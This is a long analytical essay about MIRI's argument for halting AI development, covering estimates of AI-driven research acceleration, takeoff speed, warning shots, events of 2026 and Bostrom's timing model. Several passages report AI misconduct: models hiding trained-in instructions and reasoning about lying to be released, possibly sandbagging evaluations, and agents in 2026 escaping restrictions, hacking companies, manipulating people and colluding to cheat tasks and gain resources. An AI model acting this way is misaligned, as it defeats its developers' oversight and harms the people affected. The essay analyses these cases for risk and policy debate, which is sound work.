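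Even an accurate index could rise steadily for years while most of the acceleration was still to come in the last few per cent, much as MIRI fears. Suppose the AI-led share *s* of the work took no time at all, while people did the rest at their usual speed. Research would then go 1/(1 − *s*) times faster, which is the chain-reaction formula again. The speed-up would be only 1.35-fold at 26%, but tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. The same formula also limits acceleration for as long as some of the work needs people. If they have to do a tenth of it, research can never go more than ten times faster. Experiments also need computing time, which may not shrink when an AI designs them.

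### An estimate of *k* for AI research

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, most of them at universities, come closest to calculating *k* for AI. They ask under what conditions AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It requires each gain in capability to speed up research enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, new ideas have become so much harder to find that steady progress has needed ever more research.

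In their model, three quantities multiply together, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

- **The return to research** compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have been tripling every year, so the ratio is 1.
- **The response of capability to better algorithms** is about 6.5. They take it from the relation between computing power and Epoch's index, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more computing power does.
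- **The response of research to capability** is the extra research effort gained from one more point on Epoch's index. They have almost no direct evidence for it.

The product exceeds 1 if the last quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

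To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Fourfold growth over 16 points is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have required roughly tenfold growth, so they conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough". The fourfold figure is very likely too high, and people's work is only one input to AI research, so the true effect on research is probably even smaller.

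This is reassuring, but the inputs are so uncertain that the conclusion could change. Cunningham and colleagues list a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold, and a recent estimate that AI algorithms as a whole improve tenfold a year rather than threefold. Putting these figures into their formula, with everything else unchanged, gives the following values.

| Productivity gain over 16 points | Yearly improvement in algorithms | *k* | 1/(1 − *k*) |
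|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Threefold | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| Twofold | Threefold | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| Fourfold | Threefold | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| Twofold | Tenfold | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Fourfold | Tenfold | 1.18 | No limit |

The last column shows how much the feedback in the model multiplies an outside boost to research if the three quantities stay constant. The values of *k* range from 0.14 to 1.18, whereas Fermi could give his to four decimal places. The bottom row is probably too high, because it combines the two most generous inputs. OpenAI has also said that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster, the return to research is lower than the table assumes, and so is *k*.

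The average may also understate the present value. Cunningham and colleagues expect research to be growing more responsive to capability, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points, the rate over those eight was about 19% a point, which is above the threshold.

AI companies could narrow this range by publishing data they already have or could collect. Cunningham and colleagues ask them how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research budgets, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A controlled trial of how much each new model speeds up research would help most. A better gauge of AI is therefore possible, but most of the information it requires is inside the companies that outsiders would want to check.

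### A threshold that is not a capability level

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition differently, and his version supports MIRI's case more strongly. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. It is the boost a better model could give research, times the share of that boost that reaches the next model, divided by how quickly research gets harder. When the number is above 1, small gains grow from one model to the next.

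Suppose a gain in capability makes research 20% more productive but further progress 8% harder. If half of the productivity boost remains after testing, review and failed experiments, the reproduction number is 0.5 × 20/8 = 1.25. If slow reviews reduce the remaining share to 30%, the number is 0.75. Two companies could therefore use the same model and be on opposite sides of the threshold of 1, so no score on a capability test could show which side a company was on.

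Burtsev also shows that the speed of progress is a poor guide to how close the threshold is. More money, chips and researchers can produce rapid progress even with a reproduction number below 1, so a company that has just passed 1 may at first look like any other fast-moving company. Improvements also spread between companies. If each gain at either of two companies produces 0.7 of a further gain there and 0.4 at the other, each company's own number is 0.7 but their combined number is 1.1. A company that measured only its own number could therefore find that it was below the threshold even though the industry was above it.

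These results come from a simplified mathematical model, which Burtsev offers as a demonstration rather than a forecast. In the model, gains can't multiply faster than companies build successor models, just as late neutrons slowed the reaction in Chicago. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and each new model takes six months, a small lead takes nearly three years to grow tenfold at the fastest. With new models every month, it could take less than six months. The acceleration can also end by itself when the remaining ideas get too hard. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves some parts of the process and then has to wait for the others.

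For both reasons, the critical point for AI research is different from the dangerous threshold. AI research could pass the critical point, speed up for a year and level off while people were still in control. Or AI could become extremely good at work that computers can check automatically, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at anything else. AI could also cross the dangerous threshold without any self-sustaining acceleration. A chain reaction with *k* below 1 dies out once its source of neutrons is gone, but AI keeps improving with *k* below 1 because companies keep adding researchers and chips. Even with a perfect measurement of *k*, people would have warning of only one way to reach the dangerous threshold.

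### When models recognize the test

Language models may behave differently when they are being observed. In *The Problem*, MIRI cites a January 2024 experiment in which Anthropic gave a model secret instructions during training. The model kept them hidden during testing and reasoned, not very competently, about when to lie so that researchers would release it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported similar findings about OpenAI's o1-preview later that year. MIRI worries that observers will decide this behaviour is harmless because the first models to show it do it badly.

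Both examples are old by the standards of the field, and they concern hidden intentions more than hidden abilities. Deliberately failing METR's tasks to look weaker would go further, and these experiments don't show that any model has done so. But if one did, METR's measurements would be too low, like the first estimates by Fermi's team. The error would probably grow as models improved, since a more capable model should be better at recognizing tests. Fermi's forecasts, by contrast, improved as he got closer to the critical point.

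### Does it matter how fast takeoff is?

Yudkowsky and Soares think takeoff speed affects how urgently governments must act, but they predict extinction whether it is fast or slow. They consider it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence at unprecedented speed, but their argument only requires AI to keep improving until it surpasses people. They compare waiting for AI to match humans at everything with watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the Moon. After taking millions of years to get halfway, hominids finished the journey in two days.

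Some people who share MIRI's concern about AI think takeoff speed matters much more than this. In the discussion under *The Problem*, a critic argued that the essay "effectively leans on very fast takeoff speeds" and said this was partly why he rejected its conclusions. The critic appears to be Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, since other commenters call him Ryan and refer to Redwood's work. He objected in particular to a claim that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon after.

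The history of AI supports him on this. MIRI's one-year figure for Go covers only the professional ranks. A commenter who largely defended the essay counted about eight years from the first Go programs that could play reasonably well to one that no human could match. The same process took about forty years in chess and about five in recognizing dogs in photographs. The commenter agreed that MIRI's wording was "decidedly hyperbolic", but made the fair point that the change can still be sudden for anyone who needs a job done to a certain standard, because on the day AI meets that standard it is already faster and cheaper than a person.

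A second critic, whom the thread calls Buck, apparently Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, argued that if AI spent several years near human level, everyone would see how important it was. Its arrival might then serve as the fire alarm that Yudkowsky said would never come. Researchers could study these systems to learn when dangerous goals appear and test ways of preventing them. They could also put many of the systems to work on alignment or use them to guard more powerful ones. The human-level systems might be dangerous too, but he thought people could probably control them. He estimated that a three-year window would cut the chance of an AI takeover to about a third of what it would otherwise be.

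A threefold reduction would cut MIRI's figure of at least 90% to about 30%. That is still an enormous risk, and Shlegeris himself puts the overall chance of takeover at about 35%. But the reduction would mean that takeoff speed does affect the outcome. Greenblatt is more hopeful. He thinks there is around a 60% chance that AI won't scheme against its developers until some time after it has overtaken the best human experts at nearly everything. He puts the chance at about 35% that this happens, there is enough time, and people successfully hand alignment research over to AI.

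A reply from MIRI's side called such hopes a collection of long shots whose failures are probably connected. The objection matters because having several plans helps less if they tend to fail together. Five independent plans, each with a 20% chance of working, give a 67% chance that at least one will work. If all five depend on the same thing and so succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 20%. Many of the plans for a window near human level do all depend on AI being able to do useful alignment research and on people being able to tell whether it has done it properly.

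The disagreement over speed is therefore largely a disagreement over alignment. MIRI thinks alignment may need decades of work, so three extra years would change little. Its critics think AI could do much of that work in the time available. MIRI also says that some problems won't appear until an AI is powerful enough for mistakes to be fatal. More time wouldn't change that, but it would give people more practice beforehand. Whether that practice would be enough depends on how much changes between the last safe system and the first dangerous one, which nobody has measured either. Someone already sure that alignment is out of reach can reasonably conclude that takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome, but that conclusion can't be used to persuade anyone who isn't sure.

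A gradual takeoff could still come early. In 2021 Yudkowsky debated the subject with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects takeoff to be more gradual. Christiano's essay, which the two discuss in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"*, has a section headed "Slower takeoff means faster progress". If AI improves gradually, weaker systems will already be speeding up research and the economy before superintelligence exists. On this view, the period when AI is near human level may have already begun. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions made by people and by Claude. Models released in 2025 did better than the human researchers 50% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. This is one company's test of its own model on one kind of decision, but the result is roughly what the start of a gradual takeoff would look like,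 and a fast takeoff could begin in the same way.

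## Why not wait and halt later?

A government could accept that a dangerous threshold exists and that nobody can measure the distance to it, and still decide not to halt yet. It could let companies keep improving AI while it prepared for a halt, then call one when the danger looked closer. People would benefit from better AI until then, and a later halt might be better informed and better supported.

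### The case for waiting

A government that waited until 2029 would know more than one that acted today. Cunningham and colleagues have listed the figures that would show how strongly AI is speeding up AI research, and AI companies already hold many of them. If the figures were low, governments that had waited would have avoided the very expensive mistake of halting AI.

Evidence of this kind does change minds. In November 2026 many forecasters revised their dates after METR staff reported on AI development from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, an entry in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that they should have revised them months earlier. Paul Christiano, who had long expected a gradual takeoff, now said that AI might take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting,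 and he puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little below 50%. But if Christiano is right, the evidence that persuaded people may have come a year or less before an AI takeover, and a worldwide halt would probably take longer than that to set up.

Political support could also grow. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which wrote the first assessment of catastrophic AI risk commissioned by the US government. In Liron Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they call a treaty a non-starter today because the Senate would have to ratify it. They expect a rogue AI to cause a deadly disaster, such as a month-long blackout that affects 93 million people and kills two million. They think Trump and Xi would then deal with each other directly. On this view, campaigners should spend the years before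 the disaster preparing the tools that would make such a deal last.

Waiting would also give safety researchers more capable models to study and more time to make discoveries. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that in autumn 2026 researchers claimed that individual neurons in AI models mostly have a single meaning that people can identify and label. He thought the first reactions were overblown, but he still lowered his estimate of how hard it will be to understand these systems. Such discoveries support continued research more than continued scaling, because researchers could keep studying existing models under MIRI's halt. The argument for waiting holds only if they will soon run out of things to learn from those models.

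The best argument for waiting is probably that governments can muster the political will for a halt only once. A halt takes money and effort every year, and if it works, voters see that burden but not the disaster it prevented. After five quiet years the coalition might fall apart, and it would be harder to win support for a second halt. A ten-year halt postpones the dangerous threshold by roughly ten years whenever it takes place, as long as it starts in time. A later halt could be more useful, because researchers would spend it working on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built this idea into a model of a late pause.

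A government would gain from waiting only if it stopped close to the threshold without crossing it. In the earlier example, today's best model scores 100 and the threshold could be anywhere between 110 and 200. A government that saved its ten years until AI reached 150 would have a 44% chance of being too late.

Early alarm can also backfire. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that people who warned that AGI was close ended up speeding AI development by giving AI companies free publicity and helping convince the White House that language models were critical to the country's survival. Marcus can't show how governments would have behaved without the warnings, and the companies were making large claims about their products anyway. His complaint applies most clearly to people who name a near date, which MIRI mostly avoids, though Soares came close to doing so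 in his recent interview.

### What a later halt would face

Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically good enough to prevent ASI if governments adopted it today. Inspectors could enforce it because frontier AI requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips from a concentrated supply chain. But Scher and colleagues expect that the longer governments delay, the more likely it is that chips will have spread, the supply chain will have become less concentrated and AI will be rapidly improving itself.

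To find chips sold before tracking began, governments would have to piece together sales records, electricity use, whistleblower tips and intelligence reports. Every year of untracked sales makes this a bigger job. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* recounts allegations that smugglers took billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into China. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, one billion dollars buys 32,000 of them, enough for 2,000 clusters of the largest size the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites.

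A state that saw a halt coming would also have a reason to fill a secret facility with chips before it began. Scher and colleagues make assurance against secret projects a central aim of the agreement. That assurance would be harder to provide after years in which governments had openly discussed a halt while nobody was counting chips.

Delay might make verification easier by giving engineers time to develop the tamper-resistant mechanisms that Scher and colleagues want on chips to show what the chips are doing. The Harrises say that nobody can yet confidently verify whether China has stopped. Scher and colleagues would start with human inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips. Inspectors can only watch the sites they know about, so the two sides disagree largely about hidden chips. A few years' delay would help with these only if manufacturers built the new mechanisms into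 chips during that time; otherwise, there would be more chips to look for.

The economic argument against delaying a halt is easy to overstate, because MIRI's proposal would leave existing AI in use. A hospital or bank that relied on a 2026 model could keep it. Opposition would come mainly from people whose wealth depends on AI getting better. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* describes a political system receiving tens of millions of dollars from the AI industry. The article, published before Anthropic's stock market listing in November, reported a projected value of $2 trillion for the company. If pension funds buy shares in companies like this, ordinary savers will lose money from a halt too.

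Armed forces may resist a halt for similar reasons. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay on which disasters might change AI policy, reports that some 80,000 US personnel use the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors to help choose targets. Image recognition made targeting ten times faster, and language models then made it five times faster again. Commanders who have seen those gains are unlikely to want the next version banned.

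The main problem with halting later would be the models that companies had already trained. A halt today can leave existing models alone because people still control them. But if governments wait until the best models can do most AI research, a ban on large training runs wouldn't stop someone from running a thousand copies of such a model to develop better algorithms. Governments would then have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Users would lose something they already relied on, and if the developer had published the model, nobody could take it back. Scher and colleagues want to halt before AI reaches this stage, and they cite independent experts whose median dates for it range from 2028 to 2033. A government that planned to act in 2030 might therefore need a much harsher halt than the one MIRI proposes now.

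### How quickly a compute limit wears out

Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability *r*-fold every year. What takes 10^24 FLOP today will then take 10^24/*r*^*t* after *t* years. It reaches 10^22, the top of the draft's unmonitored range, when *r*^*t* = 100. This gives

*t* = ln 100 / ln *r*.

MIRI uses a threefold annual fall. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the fall at about sixfold, with wide uncertainty, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a recent estimate of tenfold.

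| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until a 10^24 FLOP capability takes 10^22 |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 |
| Threefold | 4.2 |
| Sixfold | 2.6 |
| Tenfold | 2.0 |

Governments could respond by lowering the limits. To hold AI at the same level of capability after a hundredfold fall in the compute needed, they would have to ban training above 10^22 FLOP and monitor everything above 10^20. Under the draft's assumptions, a single H100 reaches 10^20 in a little over a day. If the sixteen-chip rule were tightened to keep its two-year margin under a 10^22 ceiling, it would allow only about a sixth of one chip. Inspectors would have to track individual chips, and possibly many ordinary computers. These figures assume that better algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones, which may not be true.

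But a government that halted later would only need to keep AI below the dangerous threshold, not at its 2026 level. Suppose that reaching the threshold would take 10^28 FLOP with today's algorithms. If the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, it would be 12.6 years before anyone could reach the threshold with an unmonitored 10^22 FLOP, or 7.7 years if it falls by a factor of six. If reaching the threshold would take only 10^26 FLOP today, the figures are 8.4 and 5.1 years. Nobody knows how much compute it would take today, so nobody knows how long such a compute limit would remain useful.

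MIRI's argument about algorithms therefore depends partly on timelines. If superintelligence is far off because algorithms are improving slowly, the limits also lose their effect slowly, as the top row of the table shows. If it is far off because it needs an enormous amount of computation, the limits start further below what it needs. In both cases, a government that expects a late arrival has more time to act.

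The exception is a world in which developers run out of money for ever-larger training runs while algorithms keep improving. Superintelligence might then arrive late but be cheap enough for many companies and states to build, and whoever enforced a late halt would have to monitor far more potential developers.

### Waiting for a warning shot

Many people who would rather wait expect a warning shot to make it clear when to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares discussed this hope in August 2025 in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book. They thought a clear warning shot was unlikely and doubted that people would respond well to one, though they didn't claim to know whether a major incident would happen.

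Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010, people sometimes argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models later did both in laboratory tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". They think this is partly because the incidents happened in the least worrying way possible: the models tried to escape only some of the time, only in contrived tests, and might have been playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that it wouldn't be news when AIs tried a little harder to escape.

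Yudkowsky and Soares also saw a good chance that people would draw the wrong lesson from a real disaster. A superintelligence that turned on humanity would leave nobody to learn from it, so a disaster that people survive must come from a weaker AI. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares cited the response to COVID-19. Researchers still argue over whether the virus came from a laboratory, but governments did not respond to that possibility with a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

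MIRI accepts that a shock can sometimes lead to drastic action against something else. After the September 11 attacks, the US overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. A minor AI disaster might lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in several governments had already prepared for a ban.

A second page of the supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, argues that a warning is useless to people who don't know how to read it. OceanGate, a company that took tourists to the wreck of the Titanic, fitted its submersible with sensors to monitor the hull. In July 2022, after passengers heard a loud bang, the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company didn't recognize this as an emergency, and the submersible imploded on a later dive in June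 2023, killing everyone aboard. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are in the same position because they have plenty of measurements but no theory of which ones mean danger. The comparison is fair up to a point. Better theory might have helped OceanGate, but so would listening to the director it fired after he warned in 2018 that the design was unsafe and that monitoring wasn't enough.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* explains in more detail what would make a warning work. The event has to happen in time, make a strong impression, arrive suddenly and surprise people. The public also has to blame AI and turn against developing more of it, and someone needs to have a policy ready. The essay applies most of these conditions to several possible disasters, and each disaster would have difficulty meeting at least one.

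A pandemic would certainly make an impression, but it might be impossible to show that AI had helped cause it. Even the geographic origin of the 1918 flu remains unresolved. Attacks on infrastructure don't always make an impression. A 2015 cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and was little noticed outside the security community. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline did no physical damage, but people remembered it because it caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the US. If a hostile state were behind an attack, the public would probably blame that state rather than AI. The public could also blame a state for the Harrises' blackout, unless investigators quickly proved that a rogue AI was responsible.

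Others think recent events favour waiting. The cybersecurity expert Zack Korman, in Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, expects security failures to give people many chances to learn and, if necessary, stop. *My p(doom) is 17.42. Here's why* goes further and claims that the past year's warning shots have disproved the idea that AI would jump from harmless to capable of causing extinction. "Disproved" is too strong, because small incidents show that some trouble comes before catastrophe but don't rule out a large jump later. *Preparing for a warning shot* claims more cautiously that the old assumption of no meaningful warnings "looks weaker than it used to". It calls for more people to plan for ambiguous warnings, which almost nobody is doing.

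How safe it is to wait depends on how often useful warnings come compared with the hazard rate. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a warning strong enough to cause a halt, and the hazard rate is 8% a year, near the low end of what MIRI's briefing implies. The chance that the warning comes first is about 20/(20 + 8), or 71%. If the halt then has a lead time of two years, the chance of getting through it safely is 0.92², or 85%. Waiting for the warning therefore succeeds about 60% of the time, compared with 85% if a government decides to halt today. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, the figures are 93% and 98%. Waiting lowers the chance of success by about 24 percentage points in the first case and only 5 in the second.

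The 20% is invented, and both rates would probably rise as AI became more capable. The Harrises would also object that a worldwide halt isn't an option today because it lacks the votes. If so, MIRI's campaign can't produce the 85% by itself, though it might make a useful warning more likely. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already understand what it means, so campaigners have to do the same persuading whether or not they expect one.

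### What happened in 2026

Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien's anniversary review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), describes a serious test of the 2025 prediction that came within a year. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, began breaking out of their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. By July, agents were hacking other companies. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Large groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks and gain resources. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August outsiders learned that the events had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

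AI companies responded by pausing some of their training. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again and, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #188*, withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures.

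The largest public reaction came after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit on 8 September and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reported more than 150 million views within days and an enormous surge in demand for regulation. Yudkowsky and Soares had already written that public opinion might turn without a disaster. The summer's incidents had probably made people more willing to listen, but it is hard to tell how much of the reaction they caused.

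The political response was quick and mostly voluntary. Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for coordinated limits on the speed of AI progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. Later in September, the heads of the main AI companies signed a White House accord on safety, which Mowshowitz calls, in quotation marks, "morally binding". The accord cleared the way for the companies to agree on shared safety standards. The Associated Press reported that President Trump presented it as an agreement to "self-police". The US and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

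Congress was discussing stronger measures. By the autumn, it had at least two proposals for regulating frontier AI to consider, the FRONTIER Act and a weaker draft bill from Anthropic. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November that Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was responding to a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that superintelligence was arriving. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Despite these demands, a law was still a long way off.

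Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong that new escape attempts wouldn't be news, and their worry that people would draw the wrong lesson looks too pessimistic so far. But they also acknowledged that AIs might start acting on their own initiative in a way that frightened people, and this is roughly what happened. Agents acted against their developers' wishes, which is much closer to the danger MIRI describes than a terrorist's bioweapon would be. Politicians responded by talking about superintelligence.

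Other parts of the prediction held up better, since the warning wasn't clear. The facts came out in stages over several months, and people still disagree about what they mean. Korman sees security failures that people can learn from, while MIRI sees early signs of a loss of control. The New Republic reported Coxon's warning with some distrust, because AI companies have often raised large sums after saying their technology could destroy the world. By the criteria in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the summer's incidents rate well on blame, since AI agents plainly carried out the attacks. They rate worse on suddenness, and they disrupted few people's daily lives.

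The response also fell well short of a halt. According to Mowshowitz, by mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and cyber incidents were rising again. OpenAI released the new version of its flagship model less than two months after withdrawing the previous one.

The Harrises could reply that the summer was not a fair test, because they expect governments to act only after many people have died. Nothing that happened in 2026 contradicts them. But their plan then needs a disaster big enough to frighten two presidents, small enough to survive and early enough to leave time for a halt. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that governments could instead reach effective control through many smaller steps. The channel between Washington and Beijing could be one of them, since a worldwide halt would need the two governments to talk. They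 took about two months after the July attacks to agree on the channel, and Christiano estimated in November that AI might take over in as little as six months.

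## What does a halt cost, and how long could it last?

A halt would have drawbacks from the day it began, even if the disaster it was meant to prevent was decades away. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, giving up the American lead in AI, risking leaks of sensitive information to inspectors and opening some routes to authoritarian abuse. They don't quantify any of these drawbacks.

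Investors would probably notice the cost of a halt first. Share prices reflect profits expected years from now, so AI companies would lose value as soon as a halt looked likely, well before any customer missed a product.

The American lead is harder to value. Scher and colleagues estimate that it is about six months over the nearest Chinese company. They also think an aligned superintelligence could give its owner unrivalled economic and military power, so even a lead that short might decide who gets that power. The lead is worthless only if nobody can win the race safely. MIRI believes nobody can, but it would have to persuade an American president of this.

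Leaks are a risk because inspectors from a rival power would see developers' training code and have constant access to chips that also do ordinary commercial work. The leaks could include the algorithms that the agreement is meant to contain.

Scher and colleagues respond to the concern about authoritarian abuse by arguing that the present course is worse. A private company would probably build ASI with very little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They add that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that narrow remits and shared control could limit any new powers. The comparison is fair if ASI is close. If ASI is forty years away, governments would gain these powers today to prevent a concentration of power that would not otherwise happen until the 2060s.

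### Costs that start now and costs that start later

The losses from a halt would also begin at different times. Ordinary AI would stop improving immediately, but people would not miss out on the benefits of superintelligence, if it turned out well, until the time it would have arrived.

To see how the cost of a halt builds up, suppose that better ordinary AI would have raised the growth of world output by half a percentage point a year, which is an invented figure. Output would be 0.5% lower after one year of the halt, 5% lower after ten years and 15% lower after thirty. The losses would add up to about a quarter of one year's output over ten years and more than two years' output over thirty, so a halt three times as long would cost over eight times as much.

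The world would start losing the benefits of better AI as soon as a halt began, whether superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 or 2070. The size of the loss depends partly on the timeline, since faster progress would have made AI more useful along the way.

The later superintelligence would have arrived, the later people feel the loss from delaying it. Suppose a halt from 2027 to 2037 delays it by ten years. If it would have arrived in 2030, people go without its benefits from 2030 to 2040. If it would have arrived in 2070, they go without them from 2070 to 2080, and until then they lose only better ordinary AI. Many economists would also give the later loss less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a loss that begins in 2070 counts about 30% as much as the same loss beginning in 2030.

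Someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks it might go well should therefore take seriously the benefits lost by delaying it, which can be enormous.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the best-known attempt to calculate the harm a halt would do. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. A successful superintelligence might cure disease and reverse ageing, so people it could have saved would die during each year of delay. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

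Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and he leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, the expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

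The more useful model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. It has four variables:

- *m*₀, the yearly death rate before launch, which is 1/40
- *m*₁, the yearly death rate after a successful launch, which is 1/1,400
- *p*₀, the chance that a launch today would kill everyone
- *r*, the rate at which safety work reduces that chance (if the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*))

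The delay that gives people the longest expected life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

unless the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, in which case they should launch at once.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year cuts it by five percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so waiting is clearly worth it. After 9.4 years the risk is down to 19%. Another year would cut it by only about two points, which no longer makes up for the deaths.

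| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Most of the delays are short, but estimates like MIRI's make them longer. At a starting risk of 90%, the formula gives a delay of 15 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 26 years if it falls by 1%. So even someone who cares only about people now alive would wait for decades if they agreed with MIRI about the danger and how slowly alignment research advances. If the starting risk were 10%, which Scher and colleagues call unacceptable, the same person would launch immediately unless safety work could cut the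 risk by about a fifth every year.

The formula also gives the level of risk people would accept at the end of the wait, which depends on how fast safety improves and hardly at all on the initial risk. If the risk falls by 50% a year, they wait until it is about 3%, but if it falls by 1% a year, they launch as soon as it drops below 69%. Very few people would agree to launch at that level of risk, even if doing so maximized their life expectancy.

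### How far the numbers can be trusted

Bostrom adds three refinements cumulatively. He first discounts future years of life by 3% a year, then assumes life after superintelligence is twice as good, and finally treats each extra year of life as worth somewhat less than the one before. He finds that the basic pattern still holds, which is true when safety work is reasonably fast but much less so when it is slow. With a starting risk of 80%, the best delays are as follows.

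| Version of the model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14.3 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 75.8 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | 27.1 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 31.7 years | 12.5 years |

MIRI expects slow progress, so its own case falls in the column where the answer ranges from 14 to 76 years.

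Bostrom's model also starts with too high a death rate. Deaths of 170,000 a day come to about 62 million a year, or a little under 0.8% of the world's population, but the model has 2.5% dying every year because it spreads an average of 40 remaining years evenly over everyone. Most people are young enough that few of them will die in the next decade. The best moment to launch depends on the death rate at that moment. If it were 1% a year, the best delay in the example with a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress would be about 17 years rather than 9.4. The model therefore overstates how many people would die during a short halt, though actual deaths would catch up with its estimate in a long one.

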